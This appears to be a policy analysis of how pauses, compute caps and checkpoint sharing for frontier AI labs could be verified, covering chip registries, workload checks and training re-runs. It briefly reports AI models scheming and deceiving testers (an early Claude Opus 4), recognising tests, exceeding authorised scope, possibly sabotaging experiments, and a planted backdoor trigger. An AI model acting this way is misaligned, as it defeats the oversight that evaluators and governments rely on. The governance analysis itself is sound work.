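On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company wants the time for security and alignment work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, that it might be extended, and that these measures were experiments, not permanent commitments.

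ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the news to Amodei, whose statement is most of the evidence the public has. Outsiders can't tell whether the run would have been ready to start in November or see what the chips are doing in the meantime. If Anthropic used them for thousands of small experiments on training methods, it could start in January with a better recipe and lose little ground. Reports of OpenAI's halts in August and September also rely on the company's own account.

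None of this suggests that either lab lied. But a pause is verified only if the lab states in advance exactly what it won't run, and someone outside the lab sees records that would show whether it did. In Anthropic's case, an embedded evaluator could do this in days with existing technology, by comparing the original training schedule with the log of jobs on the company's clusters.

### What an agreement could limit

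The proposals of 2026 mostly target one of three things, and an inspector would need different evidence for each.

| What the rule limits | Example of a rule | What an inspector would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | No training run above a set number of computing operations, or no training at all | Every large group of chips, and the size and length of any training run on it |
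| Share of compute spent on research | At most 15% of a lab's compute goes to making models more capable | The lab's total compute and the purpose of each job |
| Automated AI research | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models the staff and agents use, and for which tasks |

A limit on training compute is the simplest limit to state because operations can be counted. A complete ban on training is easier to verify, since the inspector only has to find out whether any training is taking place. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary ban in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers, so they would keep earning money but couldn't train. They could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their researchers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

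The second kind of limit lets training continue at a slower pace. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company regularly disclose how it divides its compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. They say a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and governments would have to use it to put something more durable in place.

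The auditor's main problem is deciding what a job is for. An experiment on how a model reasons might make the model both safer and more capable. AI Futures Project proposes to avoid the question by reserving a minimum share for safety research, eventually perhaps 25%, and making companies publish nearly all the code and results from it. A lab that slipped capabilities research into this share would be making discoveries that its competitors could use. However, labs would keep their best methods out of the published work, which could make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The group would therefore start at about 5% and adjust the rules before raising the share.

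A lab could also disguise research as customer use. A customer could have the model produce training data, filter it and send the best examples back to the lab. Under the AI Futures Project's version, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations.

Limits on automated research target the process that worries the labs most. The AI Futures Project suggests that only models trained at least nine months earlier be allowed to help with AI research. According to Diario TI, Amodei has proposed a much shorter legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would apply only to a much more capable model and would exempt safety work. Under either rule, an inspector would have to decide whether a task counts as AI research, and may not be able to tell from a request to speed up some code what the code is for. An exception for safety work makes this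 even harder.

An age limit does have a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI can greatly speed up AI research should expect the rule to have little effect on them and may therefore accept it. In AI Futures Project's modelling, an age limit also slows progress less than compute shares do at first, but more as models become very capable, which is when the group thinks extra time is most valuable.

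But an age limit doesn't remove the need to count compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a lab could evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An auditor who read every log on the official cluster would not find that work.

Amodei prefers a different rule, under which a qualified agency would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Similarly, AI Futures Project would ideally cap the risk of catastrophe that independent assessors estimate for each company. Such rules are closer to what people care about, but they bring back the difficulties of model testing, including models that recognise when they are being tested. They also leave more room for political favouritism than a compute limit,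 which applies to every company in the same way.

### Finding the chips

Computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so others can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to sell someone chips. A chip's computing capacity is easy to measure. The chips come from a complex supply chain with few producers at its key steps.

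Under a chip registry, manufacturers would report the serial number and buyer of each advanced chip, and owners would report when they moved, resold or scrapped one. Inspectors would visit data centres and check a random sample of chips against the register. The registry would be weak at first, because someone would have to trace all the chips that companies had already bought before inspectors could draw any conclusion from a missing one.

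Satellites can spot large data centres during construction, and power records show how heavily a known site is being used. Power records are good evidence of a complete shutdown, since a site with its chips off draws very little power. Anything less than a shutdown is hard to confirm this way, because chips use a lot of electricity whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

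*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready to deploy. A strict international pause on training would therefore be very costly today, because it would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could reopen for permitted work.

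### Finding out what the chips are doing

Network traffic is one clue to whether a lab is still training a large model. During pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. Serving a finished model needs much less traffic between distant parts of a cluster. A network tap, a device that records the data passing along a cable, could help an inspector tell pretraining from serving. Reinforcement learning would probably be harder to spot, because the model spends much of that stage attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

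Inspectors could also check what the chips are computing. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes methods for showing that chips are doing only inference, meaning that they run a permitted model without changing it. In sampled recomputation, the lab records the requests its model receives and the answers it gives. An inspector then reruns a random sample of the requests on the permitted model and checks whether the answers match. A zero-knowledge proof would let the lab show mathematically, without revealing the weights, that it ran the permitted model, although such proofs have generally required far more computing than running the model itself.

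Matching answers show only that the lab recorded this work accurately. The chips might also have done work that wasn't recorded, so the inspector has to compare the recorded work with the chips' total capacity over the same period. If the records account for 60% of a cluster's capacity, the lab has to explain the other 40%.

Lui warns against putting most of the effort into inference-only methods. They suit a complete pause on training, but a slowdown needs training verification, which checks that permitted training stays within the agreed limits. Training verification is technically harder, but it would let labs continue some useful work.

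A lab's chips could provide evidence that it has paused or slowed development. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can produce a signed statement of which software is running. AI Futures Project thinks a company would struggle to fake this statement without physically tampering with its own data centre, and considers such tampering unlikely. A government has more means and more reason to tamper, so an agreement between rival states would need more tamper-resistant hardware.

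More than two dozen researchers proposed a blunter solution in October, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, they want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would run existing models efficiently but be of no practical use for training new ones, so inspectors would have less need to check what each new chip was doing. They would still have to monitor or retire the training chips already in use, and manufacturers would need time to design and produce the new ones.

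### Re-running training from checkpoints

If a lab may train within limits, an inspector could check its account of a training run by repeating parts of it. Yonadav Shavit set out the basic design in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It works roughly as follows:

1. The lab saves checkpoints throughout the run, along with a record of the data, code and settings it used between them.
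2. Software built into the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
3. The inspector collects snapshots from a sample of chips and asks the lab which training run each one came from.
4. The inspector picks stretches of that run at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and repeats the training with the recorded data and code.
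5. If the result matches the lab's next checkpoint, the record for that stretch is probably genuine.

The snapshots are meant to stop a lab from training one model and presenting the records of another. If a snapshot doesn't match any declared run, the lab has trained something it didn't report.

The inspector need not repeat much of the run. Suppose the lab divides it into equal segments and falsifies a fraction *f* of them. If the inspector repeats *k* segments chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

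**P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ**

If the lab falsified 1% of the training segments, rerunning 300 segments chosen at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one falsified segment. In a run with 10,000 segments, this would take about 3% of the original training compute.

Repeating a training run may not reproduce the original result exactly, even when the lab has been honest. Chips can add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences build up during training. The inspector therefore has to accept results that are close enough, and a careful cheat could try to stay within that margin. The method also requires access to the training data and code, which labs guard closely. Labs might allow that access only on a computer at their own site that both sides had examined.

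### Whistleblowers and the state of the tools

Some violations are easier for a person to notice than for a device. An engineer may know that the team's "safety project" is really meant to improve next year's flagship model, which a record of every chip and job might not show. AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how an American company divides its compute if the penalties for cheating are harsh, though it would still prefer auditors inside the company. Whistleblowers would be less dependable in a country that could imprison them.

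*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines staff-based methods with security features in chips and separate monitoring devices. They concluded that states could eventually use this combination to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, with enough overlap that the system could still work if one method failed. But some of the technology did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested against attempts to break it.

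| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Whether a known site is running | Usable now |
| Registry and site visits | Where large numbers of chips are | Needs no new technology, but someone must trace the chips already sold |
| Auditors inside the company, and whistleblowers | How a lab divides its compute | Good enough for a domestic rule, according to AI Futures Project |
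| Signed statements from chips | Which software a chip is running | Still needs development; weaker against a government than against a company |
| Network taps and sampled recomputation | Whether chips only serve permitted models | Not ready to deploy |
| Re-running training | Whether a declared run kept to the rules | Harder than checking inference, and not ready to deploy |

Estimates of how long this would take depend mostly on who has to trust the result. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose limits on American companies with essentially no further preparation, though preparation would make the limits cheaper and more effective. Larsen and Dean published their plan on 18 November and proposed starting in January. For an agreement between rival states, the nearest guide is Anthropic's remark about arms control taking decades. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down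 the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that only a small group of engineers is trying to shorten that wait.

### A compute example

To compare hiding chips with mislabelling them, suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100. Larsen and Dean illustrate their scheme with a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. If the lab put 64% of its compute into one training run, it would reach 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in 45 days.

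| Share of compute on capabilities research | Chips | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 64%, before the cap | 64,000 | 45 |
| 15%, under the cap | 15,000 | 193 |
| 15% declared and another 5% mislabelled | 20,000 | 145 |

The lab would need another 49,000 chips to get back to its old speed at a secret site. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 69 megawatts, enough to power more than 50,000 American homes. This would be hard to hide from a registry or a power company. Newer chips each do several times more work, so the site could be smaller, but it would still be a large industrial building.

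The lab could take less risk by training on 5,000 of the chips it already has while reporting that they serve customers. It would then finish 48 days sooner, and neither the power records nor the chip count would change. Only someone who checked which jobs the chips were running could notice.

Checking a small sample of the chips might be enough. The auditor expects 85,000 chips to be doing other work, but one in 17 of these is running a mislabelled job. By the same formula as before, a random check of 50 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one mislabelled job. This assumes the auditor recognises every mislabelled job in the sample. If the lab disguised its work so well that the auditor recognised only one in ten, the auditor would need to check about 510 chips. Since a larger sample is easy to draw, the scheme depends mostly on whether auditors can recognise disguised work.

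### How long the delay lasts

When no limit is in force, verification should barely delay releases, because auditors can read logs and count chips while the lab works. It mainly requires staff time and some computing power from the lab.

Once a limit takes effect, it causes a delay that lasts as long as the limit does. If every later stage takes as long as planned, Anthropic's postponement will delay its next model's release by at least 42 days. The formula for release latency doesn't include this delay. In the compute example, the cap adds 148 days to a single large run.

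Customers might not notice a pause in training for a while, because the lab can still release models it has already trained and may have more compute to serve them. A test of finished models, by contrast, holds back the release while training continues.

Waiting periods for automated research delay the models that a new model would have helped build, but not the new model itself. At the early 2026 pace of one flagship every 55 days, a lab under a 60-day wait would release its next flagship before it could use the previous one for research. Under AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, the newest model a lab's researchers could use would be about five flagships behind the latest.

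If the inspectors must confirm that some condition has been met before training resumes, a dispute over the evidence could also lengthen the pause, which is why Anthropic wants the agreement to say who decides. A fixed end date would avoid the dispute, but labs could then wait out the pause.

### Hidden computing power and better algorithms

A secret data centre is the most obvious threat to a pause. The scale of frontier training makes one difficult to build, but the threat grows the longer a pause lasts, because a smaller site has more time to catch up. AI Futures Project therefore wants governments to start limiting "dark compute", or unmonitored chips, well before an agreement. Inspectors could miss some chips as long as they found any secret programme before it produced a model clearly better than everyone else's.

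Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because a lab can make progress without adding chips. The model in *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* accounts for this by measuring capability in effective compute, which combines the operations the hardware performs with the efficiency of the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, a fixed cap on operations allows twice as much effective compute. To hold capabilities level, the cap would have to fall as software improves.

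However, finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) showed that if spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow in proportion to compute. If they are right, a cap on research compute would slow progress from better algorithms as well as progress from added compute. But their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their own software without more hardware. That scenario is close to the danger that prompted the calls for a pause, and the result doesn't show that a compute cap would prevent it, which is a reason to limit automated research as well.

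A long pause could also become dangerous to end. Chips would pile up while labs couldn't use them for training, and if the agreement collapsed, everyone could start using them at once. AI Futures Project compares this buildup to dry tinder. A slowdown that allows some training has the same problem, though it may be less likely to collapse.

### Trade secrets and China

An auditor who can tell safety work from capabilities research has to understand both, and will learn a lot about how the lab trains its models. Labs have already limited embedded evaluators' access partly for this reason, according to thezvi. An AI system could instead do the audit, report only whether the lab complied, and then have its memory wiped. This would protect the lab's secrets, but both sides would have to trust the AI auditor, and the incidents of 2026 make that difficult.

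Inspections between countries would be harder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's June proposal as an extremely complex arms control process. Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the September version. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance.

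Amodei proposes slowing down only as far as the American lead allows, and protecting that lead by restricting chip exports and making it harder for Chinese labs to copy American models. These measures may help in the short run, but they also support the Global Times' complaint. China has little reason to admit inspectors under an agreement designed to keep it behind.

AI Futures Project argues that the United States could begin a slowdown alone. It estimates that American labs lead by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. A domestic slowdown would leave Chinese labs with less to copy and give American labs time to improve their security before they build models worth stealing. If China came close to overtaking the United States, American labs could speed up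 again.

This is a reasonable case for a short slowdown, but it depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the US lead. If China needed only six months to catch up, a year-long American pause would give it the lead. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise argues that domestic rules are more promising than international ones, but it identifies the world's dependence on one narrow chip supply chain as a source of leverage. So far, the US and China have only set up a hotline for AI incidents and encouraged more cooperation, which is far less than letting inspectors into each other's data centres.

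## Sharing checkpoints before the final model exists

Checkpoint sharing is meant to let outsiders use a model before its release candidate exists. They could find a dangerous ability while the lab can still change its training plans, and could examine models that the lab uses internally but may never sell. Inspectors verifying a pause might also collect checkpoints, but as evidence of how a lab trained a model.

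METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts frontier models with cars and toys, for which a test just before sale is enough because they mainly endanger the people who buy them.

### Who gets access

The proposals differ mainly in who receives access, and the choice of recipient changes what the sharing is for.

| Recipient | Purpose | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
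| Evaluators or government testers | Find problems during training | Successive checkpoints, usually through an API |
| Competing labs | Make a private research tool less valuable | Any model that the lab's own staff use |
| The public | Let everyone see what the labs have | The full model before the lab uses it for research, or a small copy after its release |

AI Futures Project has suggested sharing discoveries as well. Its Plan A is an arms control deal under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. As part of the deal, labs would publish the new methods they find, which the plan calls total research transparency. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI risk, supports the idea because "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Outsiders would learn more about where the field is heading from published methods than from access to one model, but every other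 developer would also learn how to build the next model.

### API access or the weights

A reviewer with API access can run test suites, give the model long tasks and compare its answers with those of the previous checkpoint. The lab can log the requests, limit their number and cut off access at any time. But the reviewer has to trust that the model behind the API is the one the lab's staff use.

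A reviewer with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which shows what a determined attacker could get out of it. They can study the model's internal activity while it works, and repeat a test later on the same copy. Access to the weights is better for finding abilities that a model hides, but it is also much riskier, because a thief only has to copy the weights once, and anyone who holds them can run the model without the lab's knowledge.

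OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and published the full weights only after it saw no significant misuse. It offered the more capable GPT-3 through an API, partly because it could not adjust access to a model that people had already downloaded. The same reasoning applies more strongly to an unfinished model, because nobody has measured its dangers yet. If a reviewer needs the weights, the lab can provide access on its own computers.

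### Starting the tests early

If a 30-day review starts only when the release candidate is ready, ten days before the planned launch, it delays the launch by 20 days. If the reviewers spend the three weeks before that on an earlier checkpoint, and then need only ten days to retest the candidate, they don't delay the launch. If the retest reveals a fault that takes a week to fix, the delay is seven days. But if the model has changed so much that the reviewers have to start again, the delay is 20 days, as it would have been without the checkpoint.

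Sharing checkpoints early can also make problems easier to fix. If a lab learns of a problem halfway through training, it can change the data or rewards for the remaining stages. By the last week, it may have to repeat those stages or rely on filters around the model.

How much of the early work reviewers can reuse depends on what they found.

| Finding in an early checkpoint | Does it hold for the final model? | What to retest |
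|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous skill | Usually, though later training may hide it behind refusals | Whether the safeguards hold |
| The model lacks a dangerous skill | Not reliably, because later training may add it | The skill itself |
| The model deceives people or breaks rules | Uncertain, because later training may remove the behaviour or teach the model to conceal it | The same situations, and some new ones |
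| The model refuses harmful requests | Not reliably, because later training may weaken the refusals | The finished safeguards |

Early testing is therefore better at revealing dangerous capabilities than at showing that a model is safe to release. A lab that finds in June that its model can break into well-protected systems can start work on security immediately, but a negative result in June is only weak evidence about the version the lab will release in September.

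Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and found that in some situations it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed this largely to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. After further training, the company reported that it had mostly fixed the problem by release. Apollo's warning was correct for the version it tested but would have been misleading if applied to the released model. However, a claim that later training has removed a fault also needs a retest, preferably by the evaluator who found the fault.

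METR followed a series of models at Anthropic in 2026, but worked mainly from the company's data. It was there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and saw test results for unreleased models code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic's best model therefore changed during METR's study.

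Including the recent internal models changed METR's result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small public model, had estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.7 times their earlier rate. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that METR's estimate was 1.9 times with the internal models included. Someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and was otherwise steady.

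Even a thorough review can be out of date when it appears. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days later, when Anthropic had at least two newer models. METR's concern about the threshold probably applies to those models too, but its finding of low risk doesn't extend to them.

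### Internal model transparency

A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would use sharing to slow the race between labs. Once a lab deployed a model for its own staff, the law would require it to serve the same model to researchers at other labs. The argument has four steps:

1. Labs automate AI research largely because a better research tool gives them an advantage in everything else. A lab with the best coding model can use it to build a better science model than a rival that began ahead in science.
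2. If rivals can use the same tool, most of that advantage disappears. The rival could combine the borrowed coding model with its own scientific data and win.
3. Each lab would then prefer to let someone else build the tool, and would spend its money on other things.
4. Automated AI research would therefore advance more slowly, although no regulator had ordered a delay or judged whether any model was safe.

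The evidence for the first step is fairly good. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

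But a research advantage isn't the only reason to build such a model, because customers also pay well for coding models. Let V be the value of having the tool to oneself, s the share of that value which survives when rivals get access, R the revenue from selling the model, and C the cost of building it. A lab builds the model in secret if V + R is greater than C, and builds it under the sharing rule if sV + R is greater than C. The rule therefore changes the decision only when

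**sV + R < C < V + R**

For example, suppose V is 40, s is a quarter and C is 70. If sales bring in 50, the lab would build the model if it could keep it to itself (90 against 70), but not if it had to share it (60 against 70). If sales bring in 65, it would build the model either way. This calculation treats investment as a yes-or-no choice, while a real lab might spend somewhat less. Still, the rule would slow labs down less as they earned more from coding models.

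The second step assumes that s is small, which is doubtful. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, estimates that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to run their own models as outsiders do. The estimate is rough, and a large rival has far more chips than an ordinary customer, but it shows why two labs with the same model may not benefit equally from it. The owner's staff also know how the model tends to behave, have connected it to their own code and experiments, and keep what they discover with it secret.

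The owner could further reduce the benefit to rivals by serving a slower or weaker version, limiting the number of requests, or charging a prohibitive price. A workable law would have to regulate quality and price, so it would still need a regulator with technical staff.

### Would sharing slow anyone down?

The third step is a free-rider argument, and it may well be right in the long run. In the short run, sharing would probably speed up the field as a whole. A lab six months behind the leader would get the leader's research tool on the day the law took effect, while any cut in the leader's investment would take months to show in its models. The proposal concedes this. With more labs close to the frontier, an agreed slowdown would be harder to negotiate, but it would also be harder for any one company to end up alone with the most powerful model.

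Anthropic's redactions suggest that labs take seriously the danger of helping others catch up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also acknowledged a commercial motive. If a description of the methods would help competitors that much, access to the tool itself may help them too.

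Greater openness can also make firms less likely, at first, to stop a race before it causes a disaster, according to a mathematical model described in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). In the model, firms that trust each other very little always race to ruin, while firms with moderate trust may either stop at once or race to ruin. More transparency then lets each firm wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped before doing the same. Stopping is self-enforcing only when firms can detect a violation fast enough. The mathematical model concerns knowing whether a rival has stopped, not borrowing its tools, but regular access to a rival's best AI model would reveal a good deal about whether the rival was still advancing. Partial access might encourage firms to wait without giving them the confidence to stop.

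### Dangerous versions and hidden models

The law would have to specify whether rivals get the version a lab's own staff use, which often has few safeguards, or a safer one. Sharing the staff version would carry the same risk of leaks and escapes as cross-lab review, before the owner had finished testing the model. If the owner could add safeguards first, rivals would have a worse research tool and would not see how the internal version behaves. The incentive effect depends on equal access, and it is hard to see how one rule could provide that while also restricting access for safety.

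Giving competitors access would have some safety value. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only public ones. This law would have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack if OpenAI's staff were using it. Testers at other companies might have noticed its tendency to break rules, but they would not have seen the weakness in OpenAI's own test environment and might have found out about the model too late.

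The law would also give a lab a reason to hide its best model. The lab could limit the model to a small research team and argue that the model was not deployed, or call it an experiment. An inspector could send the same questions to the internal and shared versions and compare the answers, which is much simpler than working out what thousands of chips are doing. But this comparison only works for models the inspector knows about. To find the others, the inspector would need to interview staff, hear from whistleblowers or read the lab's internal logs.

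A law covering only American labs would leave Chinese labs free to automate research without sharing anything. Chinese labs might welcome a law that also covered them, because they would gain more than they gave while they were behind. For the same reason, the US government would be very unlikely to agree. It has already objected to letting Britain's testing institute see American models first.

The safety benefit doesn't depend on competitors having access. A law could give independent evaluators the same internal models and ban them from using the models to develop AI. This would give up the uncertain effect on incentives, but it would avoid helping the labs that are behind. It would also settle which version to share, because a few evaluators could use the internal version under tight security.

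### Using only public models for research

In *If it's not safe for the public*, a short post of 24 November 2026 that drew no comments, Brinton proposed that labs be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own AI research, the reverse of sharing internal models with rivals. Brinton argued that labs would keep their customers and could still lead China, while the public could see the tools that were speeding up progress. Brinton doesn't claim that the rule alone would slow development enough.

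The rule is simpler than an age limit on research models because release dates are public, and simpler than internal model transparency because labs don't have to negotiate access with their competitors. It would also have stopped OpenAI from using the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for research, which seems right for a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Anthropic has accepted part of the reasoning, telling Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

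However, a model can be safe enough for research but not for public release, or the reverse. One that gives good advice on making a virus could be harmless when used by a closed team working on chip efficiency, but disastrous if released. Another might do no harm as a chatbot but sabotage experiments when it has access to a lab's code. Public release is therefore a poor test of whether a model is safe for research.

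"Public" also needs a definition. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to TecAdmin, but Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only selected customers can use it. If a model counts as public only when it is generally available, Anthropic's researchers would have to use Fable. But if a limited release counts, a lab could sell a model to a single friendly company and call it released. The rule would also need an exception to allow safety testing before release.

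The most serious objection to Brinton's rule may be that it could weaken pre-release checks. At present, a lab whose launch is delayed loses sales but can go on using the model internally. Under the rule, it would also lose its best research tool until the launch, so managers would press harder to finish outside testing. Labs might release models sooner, with less checking, to be able to use them.

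### The gap between internal and public models

Brinton's evidence is a chart from METR's assessment that shows the scores of Anthropic's internal and public models over time. The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index made by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch's index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as depending on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a number *a* for how steeply scores rise with capability:

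**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable one should score higher. Fitting all the results together lets us compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks. The points have no meaning of their own, so a gap in points can only be interpreted by comparing it with other gaps on the same scale.

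Brinton compared the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 points. The gap is 5.4 points when the calculation accounts for the weeks when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn from the market, and 4.5 points under another counting method.

Epoch AI found that an 8-point gap is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. At that rate, 5 points would be about five months of progress. But the best downloadable models in 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months, which would make 5 points about two and a half months. Anthropic's version of the index may also use a different scale, so "a few months" is about as precise as the estimate can be.

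The chart dates an internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. If a smaller team had it earlier, the true gap was larger. But Infobae notes METR's warning that the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. The measurement also covers only one company over seven months, and it ends before Anthropic's November release of Claude Fable 5.2, a release that may have narrowed the gap.

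Even so, a few months is longer than the gap of about 55 days between one lab's flagship models in early 2026. An outsider who tests only released models may therefore be judging a lab by models one or two generations old. Evaluators with access to internal checkpoints would see the lab's current models.

### Small analog models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a much milder form of sharing. Any lab that releases a frontier model would also have to publish the weights of an "analog model", a smaller model with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (adjustable numbers). The lab would train it on the same data and towards the same goals, then teach it to imitate the large model. Researchers anywhere could study how it works and look for ways to make it safer, in the hope that the same methods work on the original.

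Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model. About $70,000 of that is for training. Since the lab keeps the large model's weights, it gives away far less than it would by sharing a checkpoint.

The case for sharing checkpoints early depends on whether findings transfer from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on a half-billion-parameter model with a planted back door, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Researchers found an adjustment to the model's internal signals that almost stopped the trigger from working. They translated the adjustment for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5%. In another experiment, adjustments from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters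 worked on one with 8 billion.

These are encouraging results for methods of controlling a model. But the larger models had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller ones, while a frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many as its analog. The experiments also don't show that an analog has the same dangerous skills as the frontier model. A small model may fail at a cyberattack that the large one completes, and its failure would be falsely reassuring. Upadhyay and colleagues count the analog's limited abilities as an advantage, because they make it harder to misuse.

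Analog models also come too late to serve as a pre-release check. Labs would publish them one to three months after deploying the frontier model, partly so that they could look for dangers first. Publishing them therefore wouldn't delay the release, and nothing researchers found could affect it. With three months allowed, a lab could even replace the frontier model before publishing its analog.

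## One release under each mechanism: reviewer, output, delay and gaps compared

| Mechanism and status | Reviewer | Timing | Output | Power to block | Stated review time | Observed delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-gating (in force) | The lab's own staff | Training to release | Release decision and system card | Yes, under rules the lab can change | None fixed | 17 to 47 days, if GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 | The judge profits from the release |
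| Contracted testers (in force) | Specialists such as METR and SecureBio | Last days or weeks before release | Findings for the lab | No | At least 20 working days in the EU code | None known | Most get half that time or less |
| Embedded evaluators (in force, but new) | Assessors inside the lab | Training onwards | Findings and published reports | No | Continuous | None known | The lab decides whom to admit |
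| Licensed verifiers (proposed) | Private assessors with a government licence | At least every six months | Judgement of the lab's safeguards | Only through an emergency government order | None per release | None yet | May never examine a given model |
| Cross-lab review (tried once, on public models) | Competing labs | Before release | Findings and warnings | No | One or two weeks | None; no release waited for it | Rivalry and trade secrets |
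| Government institutes (in force) | US agencies, UK AISI | Before release | Findings, mostly unpublished in the US | Not under the testing agreements | Up to 30 days in the US | Up to about two weeks for GPT-5.6 | Labs can decline |
| Standards body (proposed) | Industry-funded testers or certified auditors | Before release | Findings, later a pass or fail | Not at first | Up to 30 days | None yet | The labs pay for it |
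| Pause verification (proposed) | Inspectors and auditors | While a limit lasts | Proof that labs kept the limit | Over development, not release | As long as the limit | None verified | Shows nothing about a model's safety |
| Checkpoint sharing (in force with some evaluators, proposed for rivals) | Evaluators or rival labs | Before the release candidate | Early findings | No | None fixed | None known | Later training can change the result |

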